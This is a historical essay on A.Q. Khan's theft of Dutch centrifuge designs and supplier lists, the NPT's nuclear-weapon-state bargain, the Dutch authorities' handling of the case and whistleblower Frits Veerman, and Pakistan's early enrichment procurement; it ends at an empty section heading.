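# The A.Q. Khan network and the argument for breaking a nuclear monopoly

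## Uranium enrichment, URENCO and the nuclear powers before 1974

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who copied designs for uranium-enrichment machines while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He took the designs home and used them to build the plant that made the explosive material for Pakistan's first nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s he and his suppliers sold the same technology to Iran, later to Libya and, by most accounts, to North Korea. In February 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television that he had started the transfers himself, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him soon after. Laufer cautions in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2005) that the full extent of these dealings remains unknown.

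The dispute over Khan is mostly about how to judge him. He and his admirers defended the theft as self-defence, because India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan had no equivalent. That argument does not fit the sales well, since Libya had no quarrel with India and, according to reports Laufer collects, paid Khan more than $100 million. A broader defence, which also covers the sales, holds that the great powers had kept nuclear weapons for themselves and that anything that weakened their monopoly did some good. Whether this is right depends on which monopoly its supporters mean, since people have used the word for several quite different arrangements.

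### One machine for fuel and for bombs

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form, or isotope, that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a low level, while a bomb needs a high one. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of explosive material the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. A state can produce this material by making plutonium in a reactor or by enriching uranium.

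A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins very fast with uranium gas inside it. The heavier uranium-238 tends towards the wall, so operators can draw off gas slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves very little, so a plant links thousands of them and passes the gas from one to the next, raising the share of uranium-235 along the way.

The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapon material. According to Wood and colleagues, a plant that fuels a single commercial reactor has the capacity to supply many bombs a year, and its owners could switch purposes quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear activities, cannot stop a government from misusing a plant. Its inspectors can only raise the alarm, which is useful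 if other governments still have time to act.

Gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment technology, worried people less than the centrifuge. It pushes uranium gas through porous barriers again and again, which takes enormous plants and enormous amounts of electricity. Krass (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, recalls that after the Second World War people commonly assumed only the richest industrial countries could afford it, so experts on the spread of weapons focused mostly on plutonium. A centrifuge plant uses far less power, gives off few signs of its presence and can sit in a building that looks like any other factory. American officials had noticed this by 1960. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, a study of declassified documents, describes a report from that February in which Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory,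 concluded that a small clandestine plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The company estimated that even a country with little industry might build one in about eight years if an industrial country helped. Pakistan, supplied by European firms, later took roughly that long.

### Why the centrifuge became a secret

American scientists tried centrifuges during the Manhattan Project and dropped them, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down. The Soviet Union got further, with the help of captured German and Austrian specialists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, was released in 1956 and soon repeated his work at the University of Virginia. West German and Dutch groups had their own programmes, and the Germans published freely.

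The United States first tried to hold back centrifuge technology in 1954, when Brazil ordered three small centrifuges from a German firm. The Allied authorities who still governed West Germany refused permission at American urging, but Brazil got the machines a few years later.

By 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, thought that about twenty countries could build a centrifuge plant. Its chairman, John McCone, and the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, asked the West German, Dutch and British governments to classify new research. By 1961 the four governments had what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement, though few officials expected it to last permanently. Burr quotes McCone telling a congressional committee that controlling the secret might prove almost impossible but was "worth trying". British experts pointed out that anyone could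 already use published information to build a poor centrifuge plant and get weapon material from it.

Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, told the American visitors that the Germans had published a great deal of theory but not the practical know-how, and that withholding the know-how might be enough to prevent copying. Scholars now call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and that drawings and documents do not carry. The commission's director of classification reasoned the same way about Brazil, assuring the senators that it could not copy the three centrifuges it owned. If he and Kistemaker were right, a fairly small number of trained people and their workplaces needed guarding. In late 1966 only 495 Americans held clearance for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for information on nuclear weapons.

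Burr's evidence suggests that fear of new nuclear powers was the main motive for all this, but commercial interests were a recurring concern. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, warned a colleague that German industry would see secrecy as an American attempt to protect a monopoly in reactor fuel. The suspicion had some basis, since McCone had suggested flooding the market with cheap American fuel so that nobody else would find it worthwhile to enter the business.

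### URENCO

The nuclear fuel business brought the three European programmes together. In the 1960s most governments expected nuclear power to spread across the world, mainly through reactors that need enriched uranium, and the United States did most of the enriching. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty at Almelo, a Dutch town, on 4 March 1970. According to its text, in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), the partners expected demand for fuel to grow fast, wanted Europe to have a large enrichment capacity of its own, and thought joint work would bind its economies together. They also wanted to compete with other suppliers, and agreed to take part on equal terms.

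The British also had reasons that are not stated in the treaty. According to *Spinning into Europe* (2002), which draws on official British documents, Harold Wilson's government hoped that advanced technology would help Britain join the Common Market. It also meant to weaken France's leading role in Europe and come between France and West Germany by limiting the project to the West Germans and the Dutch. Wilson's ministers wanted a European supply of enriched uranium badly enough to risk serious friction with Washington. In 1971 the national partners founded URENCO, a consortium to run the business. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* lists them as British Nuclear Fuels, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland and the German company Uranit.

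The three governments agreed on secrecy rules before they had a joint company. A separate accord, the Dutch government's *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (1970), took effect on the day of the signing, more than a year before the main treaty. That treaty obliged each partner to ensure that nothing from the project helped a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. It also barred the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Any transfer of information or equipment to an outside country needed the unanimous consent of a committee representing all three governments.

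Two of those governments, the Dutch and the West German, had no nuclear weapons themselves, and a German enrichment plant made people nervous. Shared ownership partly addressed this, because each partner could see what the others were doing. In February 1972 the British minister David Price told Parliament that international collaboration in so sensitive a field was "in itself a valuable assurance against misuse" (Hansard, 1972). His argument was reasonable for governments, but it did not extend to individual employees. That May, Khan took a job at FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory that worked under contract for URENCO's Dutch partner.

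### The five nuclear-weapon states and their bargain

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force on 5 March 1970, the day after the signing at Almelo. Its text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limited the category to these five countries. Every other country could join only as a state without such weapons.

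The five promised not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help others make them. The rest promised not to build, acquire or seek help in building them, and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In exchange, Article IV confirmed their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and committed all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI committed all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an early end to the arms race. It sets no deadline and does not specify how many weapons anyone must give up.

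The importance of that last promise is disputed. Diplomats usually describe the treaty as resting on three equal pillars: peaceful technology, controls on the spread of weapons, and disarmament. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of teaching materials, treats this as a convenient simplification. On its account, two conflicting worries drove the negotiations. One was catalytic war, in which a smaller country's bomb drags the large powers into a conflict, and the other was how to end nuclear competition between states. The early concern, in the late 1950s, was about American plans to place nuclear weapons in the hands of West Germany and other NATO allies. Alberque (2017) shows that Washington and Moscow then drafted the central articles in close cooperation. Their wording left NATO's arrangements intact and made it harder for anyone else to get the bomb.

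The treaty's drafting history bears on the charge that it is unfair. On the three-pillar reading, the five nuclear powers promised to disarm in exchange for the others' restraint, and a country that sees no disarmament can say that the deal has lapsed. If the drafters mainly wanted to stop small arsenals from setting off large wars, restraint was valuable in itself, including to small states, and a broken promise elsewhere in the treaty would not cancel that value. The grievance is real on either reading. Wood and colleagues noted in 2008 that none of the original nuclear powers had disarmed and that the promised technical help had fallen short. They added that many governments that wanted no nuclear weapons still thought the system unjust, and that some presented their own centrifuges as a protest against it.

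Neither Pakistan nor India ever signed the NPT, so although Pakistan's bomb relied on theft, building it did not violate the treaty. Khan's known customers, Iran, Libya and North Korea, had all joined the treaty before they dealt with him.

### Three things called a monopoly

Only the United States has ever had a nuclear monopoly in the strict sense, and it lasted four years. People arguing about Khan use the word more loosely, and often don't say whose monopoly they mean.

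People who argue for breaking a nuclear monopoly sometimes mean India's lead over Pakistan. The two countries had fought three wars since 1947, and in the latest, in 1971, Pakistan lost its eastern half, which became Bangladesh. On 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, and so became the only one of the two to have shown that it could build a bomb. A Pakistani weapon would end this regional monopoly without any country outside the subcontinent having to acquire one.

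Neither theft nor a test could change the legal privilege that the NPT gives the five recognized nuclear powers. India tested its device seven years after the treaty's cut-off date for that status, and Pakistan, which tested later, has had nuclear weapons for decades without gaining it. An amendment to the treaty needs the approval of a majority of its members, including all five powers, so any one of them can block a change to the definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

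"Monopoly" can also mean the hold of a few suppliers on enrichment. Bannink (2020), in *Urenco 1970-2020*, written for the Dutch documentation centre Laka, calls enrichment before 1970 primarily a monopoly of the United States and the Soviet Union. URENCO lawfully challenged American dominance of the fuel market. But according to Wood and colleagues, only states that already had nuclear weapons and their close allies held centrifuge technology in the early years. This group differed from the five recognised nuclear powers because it included West Germany and the Netherlands, which had no nuclear weapons.

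Its secrecy was hard to reconcile with Article IV of the NPT, which called for the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. When a British MP asked in 1970 what the government had discussed with other NPT signatories before the Almelo signing, the minister, John Eden, replied that the agreement was "entirely compatible" with the treaty and so no discussions had been necessary (Hansard, 1970). He had a good legal argument, since Article IV applies only within the limits of the pledges against spreading weapons, and a centrifuge that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. But a government outside the agreement could fairly object that its members had settled the question among themselves.

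Selling centrifuges to Iran or Libya could weaken only one of the three, the suppliers' hold on enrichment. By the time the sales began, Pakistan already had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

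## The theft from the Dutch centrifuge programme, 1972–1975

When FDO hired him, Khan had lived in Europe for eleven years, married there and earned a doctorate. He spoke fluent Dutch and German and made friends easily. He also resented how India had treated Pakistan and how Europeans talked about it.

### From Bhopal to Amsterdam

Khan was born in 1936 to an educated Muslim family in Bhopal, in British India. The 1947 Partition into India and Pakistan left the family on the Indian side. Albright writes in *Peddling Peril* (2010), a history of the trade in nuclear technology, that Khan's older siblings soon left for Pakistan while he stayed behind to finish school. At sixteen he followed them alone, taking a train to the border region and then walking barefoot across about four miles of desert. Laufer writes that Khan emigrated with his family, so the story of the solitary journey may be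 exaggerated.

Khan took a degree in mathematics and physics in Karachi and worked briefly as an inspector of weights and measures. He left for West Berlin in 1961, then moved to the technical university at Delft, where he graduated in metallurgical engineering in 1967. An employer in Pakistan turned him down that year, and he went to Leuven in Belgium for his doctorate.

India and Pakistan fought two wars while Khan was a student. During the first, in 1965, he saw a documentary that blamed Pakistan and wrote to Dutch newspapers to correct it. The second, in 1971, affected him more. The Pakistani army had attacked the independence movement in East Pakistan, and millions of refugees had fled to India. According to Albright, Khan turned bitter towards the West because its press portrayed his countrymen as murderers. Like many Pakistanis, he had believed one of their soldiers was a match for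 several Indians, but that December the army surrendered after two weeks of war with India.

### How FDO got him past the rules

FDO hired Khan five months later, in May 1972. The head of its metallurgy department had studied with him at Delft and liked him, and his professors recommended him. But URENCO's rules barred anyone who was not British, Dutch or West German from seeing its secrets without special permission, and FDO should have submitted his name to the Joint Committee, which represented the three governments. Dutch officials who investigated the affair in 1979 thought it "highly unlikely" that their Ministry of Economic Affairs would have approved him.

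Albright, who draws on the classified version of their report, describes how FDO avoided the committee. It presented the job as metallurgical research and estimated that Khan would see only low-grade secrets. His supporters told security officers that he wanted to settle in the West, preferably in the Netherlands. Time reported in 1979 that Khan had written on his security questionnaire that he would soon become a Dutch citizen. Nobody checked whether he applied. The BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, found nothing suspicious about him, and a ministry official cleared him for low-level Dutch information, but not for any British or German information.

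Within a week of starting his job, Khan visited URENCO's enrichment plant in Almelo. He had good reason to go, because he needed to know how centrifuges worked to strengthen their metal parts. He had no official clearance for the plant, but Laufer notes that he returned many times with his employers' consent. Colleagues came to regard him as the materials expert for the whole Dutch project. He brought them small presents from his holidays in Pakistan, and they overlooked his breaches of the security rules.

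Khan's best opportunity came in 1974, when his employers needed someone to translate many German technical papers. The work took him to a restricted temporary building beside the Almelo plant, called the "brain box", which held highly classified designs. Laufer says Khan had unsupervised access to the German designs for 16 days. Time reports that he spent 17 days at the plant, and that staff caught him reading secret papers outside his assignment and had him sent back to Amsterdam. Albright and Laufer date his removal from sensitive work to a year later, after other warnings, so the magazine may have merged two events.

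Two years after David Price's assurance to the British Parliament, a Dutch contractor was showing the German partner's secrets to A.Q. Khan, whom neither the West German nor the British government had approved.

### The letter to Bhutto

In May 1974, two years after Khan joined FDO, India tested a nuclear device. In the Washington Examiner's *Q&A With A.Q. Khan* (2009), an email interview first published by the Swiss weekly *Die Weltwoche*, Khan said the test convinced him that Pakistan needed a similar programme and prompted him to write to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. Albright dates the letter to September 1974. Khan sent it through Pakistan's ambassador in Belgium. In it, he recalled the Muslims who had died for the creation of Pakistan and offered his help.

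"He seems to be talking sense," Bhutto wrote in the margin of A.Q. Khan's letter. He passed it to Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), who asked S.A. Butt, a science official at the Pakistani embassy in Brussels, to look into the writer. Butt confirmed that A.Q. Khan was working on centrifuges. Bhutto had already started Pakistan's bomb programme, but the PAEC was trying without success to buy a French plant that would separate plutonium. The letter offered him the other route to a weapon, through enriched uranium.

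Khan met Bhutto in Karachi during his Christmas holiday that December, and afterwards advised Munir Khan and his staff on how to obtain a centrifuge plant. The PAEC started a secret centrifuge programme early in 1975, and A.Q. Khan returned to his job at FDO.

Khan's admirers take this sequence as proof that he acted out of patriotism, in response to India. The letter supports this view, and the Dutch investigators of 1979 thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him. URENCO officials, however, speculated that Pakistani officials had recruited him early in his time at FDO and told him to stay and learn. There is some evidence that he was gathering information before he met Bhutto. In 1974, an employee of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), URENCO's Dutch partner, visited suppliers in Germany and Switzerland and learned that Khan had been making enquiries there too. The employee wondered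 whether FDO had started its own centrifuge project. Laufer writes that Khan had worried Dutch intelligence since soon after his arrival by asking technical questions unrelated to his work.

None of this shows that anyone recruited Khan. His questions could have come from ambition as an engineer, and it is unclear from the reports whether he made his 1974 enquiries before or after the Indian test. But if Laufer is right about the early 1970s, Khan was curious before the test that supposedly prompted his interest. The order of events in late 1974 is clearer. Laufer places Khan's 16 days with the German designs after the September letter, so Khan had already offered his services to Bhutto when he read them.

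### The drawings and the list of suppliers

During 1975 Khan took packets of classified drawings home to Zwanenburg, a suburb of Amsterdam. He proposed his wife as a translator of secret papers from Dutch into English, and FDO agreed although she had no security clearance. Staff from the Pakistani embassies in Belgium and France visited the house, and neighbours later told the BVD about a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates. Albright reports, with some caution, that Khan sent Butt a steady supply of design information and suppliers' names through an unidentified intermediary. Butt later said that Khan "did some daring things, risking his job and imprisonment".

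The Dutch government was slow to say how much Khan took. In January 2006 the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that Khan had probably left with no blueprints, only contacts and knowledge of URENCO's suppliers. He said no sign of stolen blueprints had appeared since 1979. Karimi, an opposition member, replied that IAEA inspectors had found drawings in Iran that reportedly matched the ones Khan took.

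Brinkhorst's version is hard to believe. A year earlier, according to the Dutch nuclear chronicle Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), the radio programme *Argos* had reported that Khan took much more advanced technology than the public knew and that ministers had kept this from parliament since 1979. The chronicle also notes that the officials' report of July 1979 recorded that Khan had obtained parts of the very advanced 4M centrifuge, but the version for parliament left this out. Laufer states flatly that Khan took copied blueprints. Albright writes that Khan obtained detailed designs of two Dutch machines and one German one, as well as information on the 4M. He calls the P-1 and P-2, Pakistan's first two centrifuge types, duplicates of machines whose designs Khan had seen. Albright and Laufer disagree about whether the P-1 came from a Dutch or a German original, but both trace it to URENCO.

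Brinkhorst was right, though, that the suppliers mattered. Laufer says Khan left with contact details for nearly 100 companies that sold centrifuge parts and materials. Time, citing a Dutch official, says Khan compiled the list from the papers he was translating.

The list mattered because Pakistan could not have built the machines from drawings alone. Khan had boasted to a colleague that he knew all the secrets of the project and could make a centrifuge himself. But he later wrote that making the components in Pakistan would have taken an enormous amount of time and that the project would probably have failed early. In the 2009 interview he described Pakistan as a country that could not then make its own sewing needles or bicycle chains.

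URENCO's suppliers held much of the know-how that Kistemaker had hoped to withhold, and a customer could buy finished parts from them without learning how to make them. Khan told his interviewer that the suppliers were businessmen, willing to sell whatever Pakistan needed. Late in 1975 he asked a Dutch firm, Van Doorne's Transmissie, whether it could make certain parts for one of his "connections". The firm's drawing office produced a drawing from his description, and it matched classified UCN designs. Nobody took up the firm's offer, but Khan had seen how readily such a company would do the work.

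Dutch officials still considered the supplier list sensitive thirty years later. Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that the government had withheld parts of the 1979 report because its information on suppliers and components amounted to a kind of shopping list.

### Suspicion without an arrest

Pakistan's first purchases exposed Khan. In August 1975 Butt telephoned an American-owned company about a type of equipment that another firm had developed specially for URENCO. He claimed to work for a Belgian nuclear company, which had no known use for it. The American-owned company became suspicious, and word reached UCN. That autumn the Pakistani embassy in Brussels sent an order to a French company, whose staff recognised that it was based on a particular UCN report. UCN found that Khan appeared to be connected with the order. UCN officials then overheard him asking their suppliers odd questions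 at a nuclear trade fair in Basel.

UCN's security staff alerted the Ministry of Economic Affairs. "It seems to me I have found a spy," an official told the minister, Ruud Lubbers. Lubbers decided against an immediate arrest and told the BVD to follow Khan. In October, FDO moved him to work unrelated to enrichment and assured him the new job was important. He probably saw through this, because he became much more careful. The BVD found no clear evidence of spying.

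Lubbers later admitted that in 1975 he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment". Albright writes that Lubbers saw Khan as a commercial threat and worried that American and Japanese competitors would get URENCO's secrets. Brinkhorst gave parliament a similar excuse for the whole period, claiming that nobody saw the centrifuge as a proliferation risk until the early 1970s. But the Dutch had agreed to secrecy in the early 1960s largely because the Americans saw that risk.

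Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister in 2006, had a better argument. He told parliament that Dutch law required firm indications of a crime before a prosecution, and that in 1975 the authorities had only suspicions. Karimi, who had read the released files, thought they had enough to justify a proper investigation, which requires less evidence than a prosecution. On 15 December Khan left with his family, apparently on holiday, and in January he resigned by letter. FDO sent him a testimonial that wished him luck, "perhaps for the benefit of your country". The Dutch government did not try to find out what he had taken. It could have warned London and Bonn, and Albright says the Almelo treaty obliged it to, but it did not. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had kept quiet for four years (Hansard (1980)). She replied that she could not discuss a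 report she had received in confidence.

In 2009 Khan gave a simpler explanation for his departure. He said his family went to Pakistan every Christmas, and on this visit he found that the PAEC had wasted a year. Bhutto asked him to stay and lead the programme, and he agreed. This may well be true, and it is consistent with Lubbers's belief that Khan had understood the signal when he lost access to the centrifuge work.

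### Whether the Americans asked the Dutch to hold off

In 2005, a year after Khan's public disgrace, Lubbers, who had since served as prime minister, gave the Japanese broadcaster NHK a different reason for the failure to stop Khan. He said that American intelligence had already been following Khan, and that Washington had asked the Dutch services to keep it informed and take no action so that it could find out what network was forming. Laufer's chronology also says that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, but it cites no source.

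The rest of the evidence is thin. Albright located the CIA's 1975 station chief in the Netherlands, who categorically denied the story, saying he had not known Khan's name and that the BVD had never briefed him about the case. According to Albright, senior officials in Washington learned of Pakistan's centrifuge project only in 1978. Donner told parliament that Dutch files showed no sign of American influence. Van Velzen, a Socialist member, pointed out that Donner had said this before admitting that the criminal file on Khan no longer existed. Donner replied that his ministry held other papers on the case, and that the criminal file would be the last place to look for traces of a foreign intelligence service.

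A denial from a former CIA officer proves little, and Albright himself believes that the agency let Khan operate in the 1980s and 1990s to collect more information. But Lubbers had a strong motive to share the blame for a decision he had made. Laufer's dates do not support Lubbers's account either, since they put both requests in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after Khan had left. Requests made then might explain why nobody arrested Khan on later visits to his wife's parents, but they cannot explain why nobody arrested him in December 1975.

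### Frits Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, was a friend and close colleague of Khan. He later told Dutch officials that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and had more than once offered him a free ticket to Pakistan.

The fullest account of how Veerman reported his suspicions is the Dutch interior ministry's internal review, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021). In 1975 he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously, told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague, and rang again when nothing happened. The reviewers could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager during a car journey, cautiously, because he knew the manager and Khan got on well. He set out his suspicions in detail only that September, nine months after Khan had left, at a meeting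 with the parent company's directors and a BVD official.

Khan kept writing to Veerman. In a letter in January 1976, he asked Veerman to empty Khan's filing cabinet on a Saturday and give the contents to Khan's wife, who was back in the Netherlands for a visit. Veerman refused. In mid-1977 Khan asked him to photograph things that Dutch law classed as state secrets. Veerman showed this letter to FDO's management. According to the BVD's notes of a 1979 interview with him, a director told him that it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of the letter and that he had better burn it. Veerman kept Khan's letters and later gave the originals to the BVD.

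In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978. He spent much of the rest of his life trying to clear his name. He said the security service and the police had questioned him about thirty times, searched his home and pressed him to keep quiet, and that the government had colluded in his dismissal. The reviewers found records of three BVD interviews and one with the police, but no sign of a search. They also found that his story had changed over the years, and his own son said he sometimes exaggerated. But many of the records no longer existed by then, and he may have felt intimidated after only three visits.

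Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about Veerman, doubts that listening to him would have kept Pakistan from getting the bomb, but thinks that better work by the BVD might have stopped Khan. The dates support van Delft. In the autumn of 1975, while the secretary was taking anonymous calls, UCN and the minister already had their own evidence from the suspicious orders and the Basel fair, and they still let Khan leave.

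### The trial

Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal investigation of Khan only in February 1981, after the world had learned about Pakistan's enrichment plant in 1979. They issued no arrest warrant, because Pakistan would not hand him over. They also investigated Van Doorne's Transmissie and FDO. FDO's former lawyer recalled that its case concerned parts the company had posted to Pakistan at Khan's request, when it still thought he was on holiday.

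Surviving descriptions suggest that the charge against Khan was narrower than espionage, although it is often described that way and Laufer writes that the court convicted him of nuclear espionage. A parliamentary committee reported in the Tweede Kamer (1981) that Khan was suspected of acts "aimed at" obtaining secret information about the centrifuge project, a charge that did not require him to have succeeded. Khan said the case rested on two letters he had written from Pakistan asking former colleagues for specific information, which fits both the committee's wording and the letters that Veerman handed over. If he was right, the charge was closer to attempted espionage and covered what he asked for after he left, not the drawings he had taken home in 1975. In 2006 Donner described the case more broadly, saying the state had prosecuted Khan for his part in Pakistan's project and for exporting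 knowledge to it.

On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. His lawyers appealed, arguing that he had never properly received the summons, which prosecutors had sent to an address where he was not living. The appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985. Donner told parliament that the appeal had left the substance of the judgment untouched and that Khan's involvement was therefore established. This was an overstatement, because the appeal court had set the judgment aside and no other court ever tried the facts.

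Donner said that the prosecutors had considered a second trial but saw no point in one, because Pakistan would not extradite Khan and they did not know where to serve a new summons. Van Velzen objected that Khan had returned to the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission. Khan cited the same visits, the last in July 1992, as evidence of his innocence. He also said that seven professors and scientists had sworn that the information he asked for had been public for decades, but if so, it is unclear why he asked Veerman to photograph it.

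Historians can no longer check much of this because the criminal file is missing. The verdict and the hearing record survive in a provincial archive. In 2005 the national archives inspectorate thought that court staff had probably destroyed the file under routine rules, but it could not rule out that someone had borrowed the file and never returned it.

### Recognition for Veerman

In July 2020 the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, which examines how employers treat staff who report wrongdoing, found it plausible that Veerman had lost his job because of his warnings, and recognised him as a whistleblower. It had no power to judge the government's conduct, but the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, agreed to have her officials look into that. They met Veerman that October, but he died in February 2021, before they had finished. Ollongren's ruling, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken's *Beslissing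 op klacht*, went to his lawyer in January 2022. She praised Veerman for doing his duty as a citizen and regretted that he had felt intimidated, but she rejected his complaint and denied that the state was liable.

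## Building the Pakistani bomb, 1976–1998

Khan joined a bomb programme that was already four years old. Perkovich (2006), in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?*, traces it to January 1972, a month after the surrender in East Pakistan, although Pakistani officials used to say that India's 1974 test had started it. Bhutto gathered the country's nuclear scientists in Multan that January and reportedly told them to build a bomb within three years, whatever it cost. He had been thinking about one since 1964, when the chairman of India's atomic energy commission, with China in mind, said on the radio that nuclear weapons could protect a country from a much stronger one. Bhutto, then a minister, saw that Pakistan faced the same problem with India. Perkovich thinks he also wanted the bomb as his own counterweight to the Pakistani army.

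India's test therefore explains Khan's letter to Bhutto better than it explains Pakistan's bomb program, though it did change Pakistan's route to a bomb. Munir Khan told Perkovich years later that the PAEC had planned to buy plants openly, learn from them, and then build its own to make plutonium. After May 1974 the supplier countries tightened their rules, and France began to insist on IAEA inspections at the plant it was selling to Pakistan, so enrichment now looked quicker.

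### A laboratory outside the PAEC

Khan started work at the PAEC early in 1976 and soon quarrelled with its chairman. "Munir Ahmad Khan and his people are liars and cheats," he wrote to Bhutto, according to the Nuclear Museum's *A. Q. Khan*. Krepon (2012), in *The Battle of the Khans*, a comment on Feroz Hassan Khan's history of the programme, suggests that A.Q. Khan would have found it difficult to work under anybody. Kazi, an admirer, says in *Dr. A. Q. Khan* that he held a post two rungs below Munir Khan, and that on 25 July 1976 he warned Bhutto he would have to leave the country. Laufer writes that Bhutto gave him control of enrichment that month, and that he founded the Engineering Research Laboratories on 31 July. If Kazi has the date right, Bhutto gave way to the threat in less than a week.

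Khan built the plant at Kahuta, east of Islamabad. In 1999 he told the journalist Imtiaz Gul that the site had to be away from normal traffic, for secrecy, but close enough to the capital for quick decisions (Gul, in *Wenn ihr uns verletzt, dann werden wir euch verletzen*, published in German).

Bhutto had freed Khan's laboratory at Kahuta from the control of the PAEC, the body in Pakistan best able to judge his work. The PAEC continued its own programme, but its chairman was now Khan's rival, so any criticism it made could be dismissed as jealousy. Foreign inspectors, who would have had access to the French plant, had none to Kahuta. Money does not seem to have been an obstacle, since Khan recalled that the politicians, the army and the scientists were all ready to pay any price. He recruited staff from abroad himself, and by 1999 he had almost a hundred scientists with foreign doctorates.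 Army officers travelled as his buyers. According to Laufer, programmes under the Ministry of Defence did not have to go through normal export controls. These freedoms suited a laboratory that had to work fast and in secret, and Khan still had them when he began to sell nuclear technology.

General Muhammad Zia ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in July 1977 and had him hanged in April 1979, but kept the enrichment plant going. On 1 May 1981 Zia renamed the laboratories the Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), after A.Q. Khan. According to Krepon, Zia played the two Khans against each other, siding first with A.Q. Khan and then with Munir Khan.

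### Buying a plant in pieces

Khan's staff worked on several stages at once, building trial centrifuges, setting up a pilot plant and drawing up plans for Kahuta while construction there was already under way. They could do this only because they bought so much of the equipment, and they used a list of suppliers Khan had brought from the Netherlands to find sellers. The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb* describes a network of scientists and army officers, posted to Pakistani missions as diplomats, who dealt with hundreds of companies in twenty or more countries. Khan told Gul that most of the goods were conventional and had many other industrial uses, and that Western firms had sent him letters and telexes begging him to buy.

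The network's early days are unusually well documented because A.Q. Khan described them in letters to a friend, Aziz Abdul Khan, a Pakistani engineer in Canada. Aziz Khan was one of dozens of scientists abroad whom A.Q. Khan tried to recruit. Aziz Khan turned the job down but sent scientific literature and spent his holidays in Pakistan training young engineers. The Canadian authorities seized the letters after arresting him in Montreal in 1980, and an American official later passed them to The Nation.

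In June 1978 a Colonel Majeed came back from Japan and reported that "all the problems" there had been solved, and Khan expected Japanese visitors the next month to supervise the work. In August Majeed left again for Germany, England and Switzerland. A German team spent five days in Pakistan. A Dr Mirza returned from training in America, and a friend in Kuwait with fifteen years' experience was due to take charge of emergency power. In the spring of 1979 Khan went to Germany and Switzerland himself to buy equipment. He wrote his letters in a code in which supplies were food and the finished factory would provide "cake and bread". The code makes some of them hard to interpret. The Nation takes a promise of "ducks from Russia" to mean Soviet equipment, which is a guess. But the letters were private and Khan wrote them at the time, so they are better evidence than the interviews he gave as a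 national hero, and they show how much he relied on foreigners.

The first serious obstacle came in the summer of 1978, when a British member of Parliament asked why a company in Britain was selling Pakistan electrical equipment of a kind used in Britain's own enrichment project. By the autumn the shipments had stopped. Khan blamed a German supplier who, he said, had written to a Labour politician out of spite after losing an order. "From everywhere our food is being stopped," he complained the following spring.

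The ban came too late to hinder Pakistan much. According to the National Security Archive's *Nationalistic Pakistani Officials Insisted That Their Country had an "Unfettered Right"* (2010), a collection of declassified American papers, Pakistan had already obtained some of the equipment and soon learned to copy it. Khan gave Gul a similar account, saying that his staff started making their own goods when Western governments began to block even harmless ones.

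British officials had been warning Washington about Pakistan's nuclear purchases since late 1977. Craig (2016), in *‘Nuclear Sword of the Moslem World’?*, gives three reasons why the warnings did not stop the purchases: the Pakistanis planned well, important supplier countries were reluctant to act, and the international rules on nuclear trade were too vague to enforce. By January 1979, American intelligence believed that Pakistan probably had all the designs and expertise it needed, and that tighter export controls could only "marginally complicate" the project.

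This overstated what Khan had. He lacked the Dutch engineers' fix for centrifuges that shook until they crashed, so his team had to find its own. The old hope of withholding know-how had some basis here, but Khan had money, foreign helpers and several years to learn.

### The first enriched uranium

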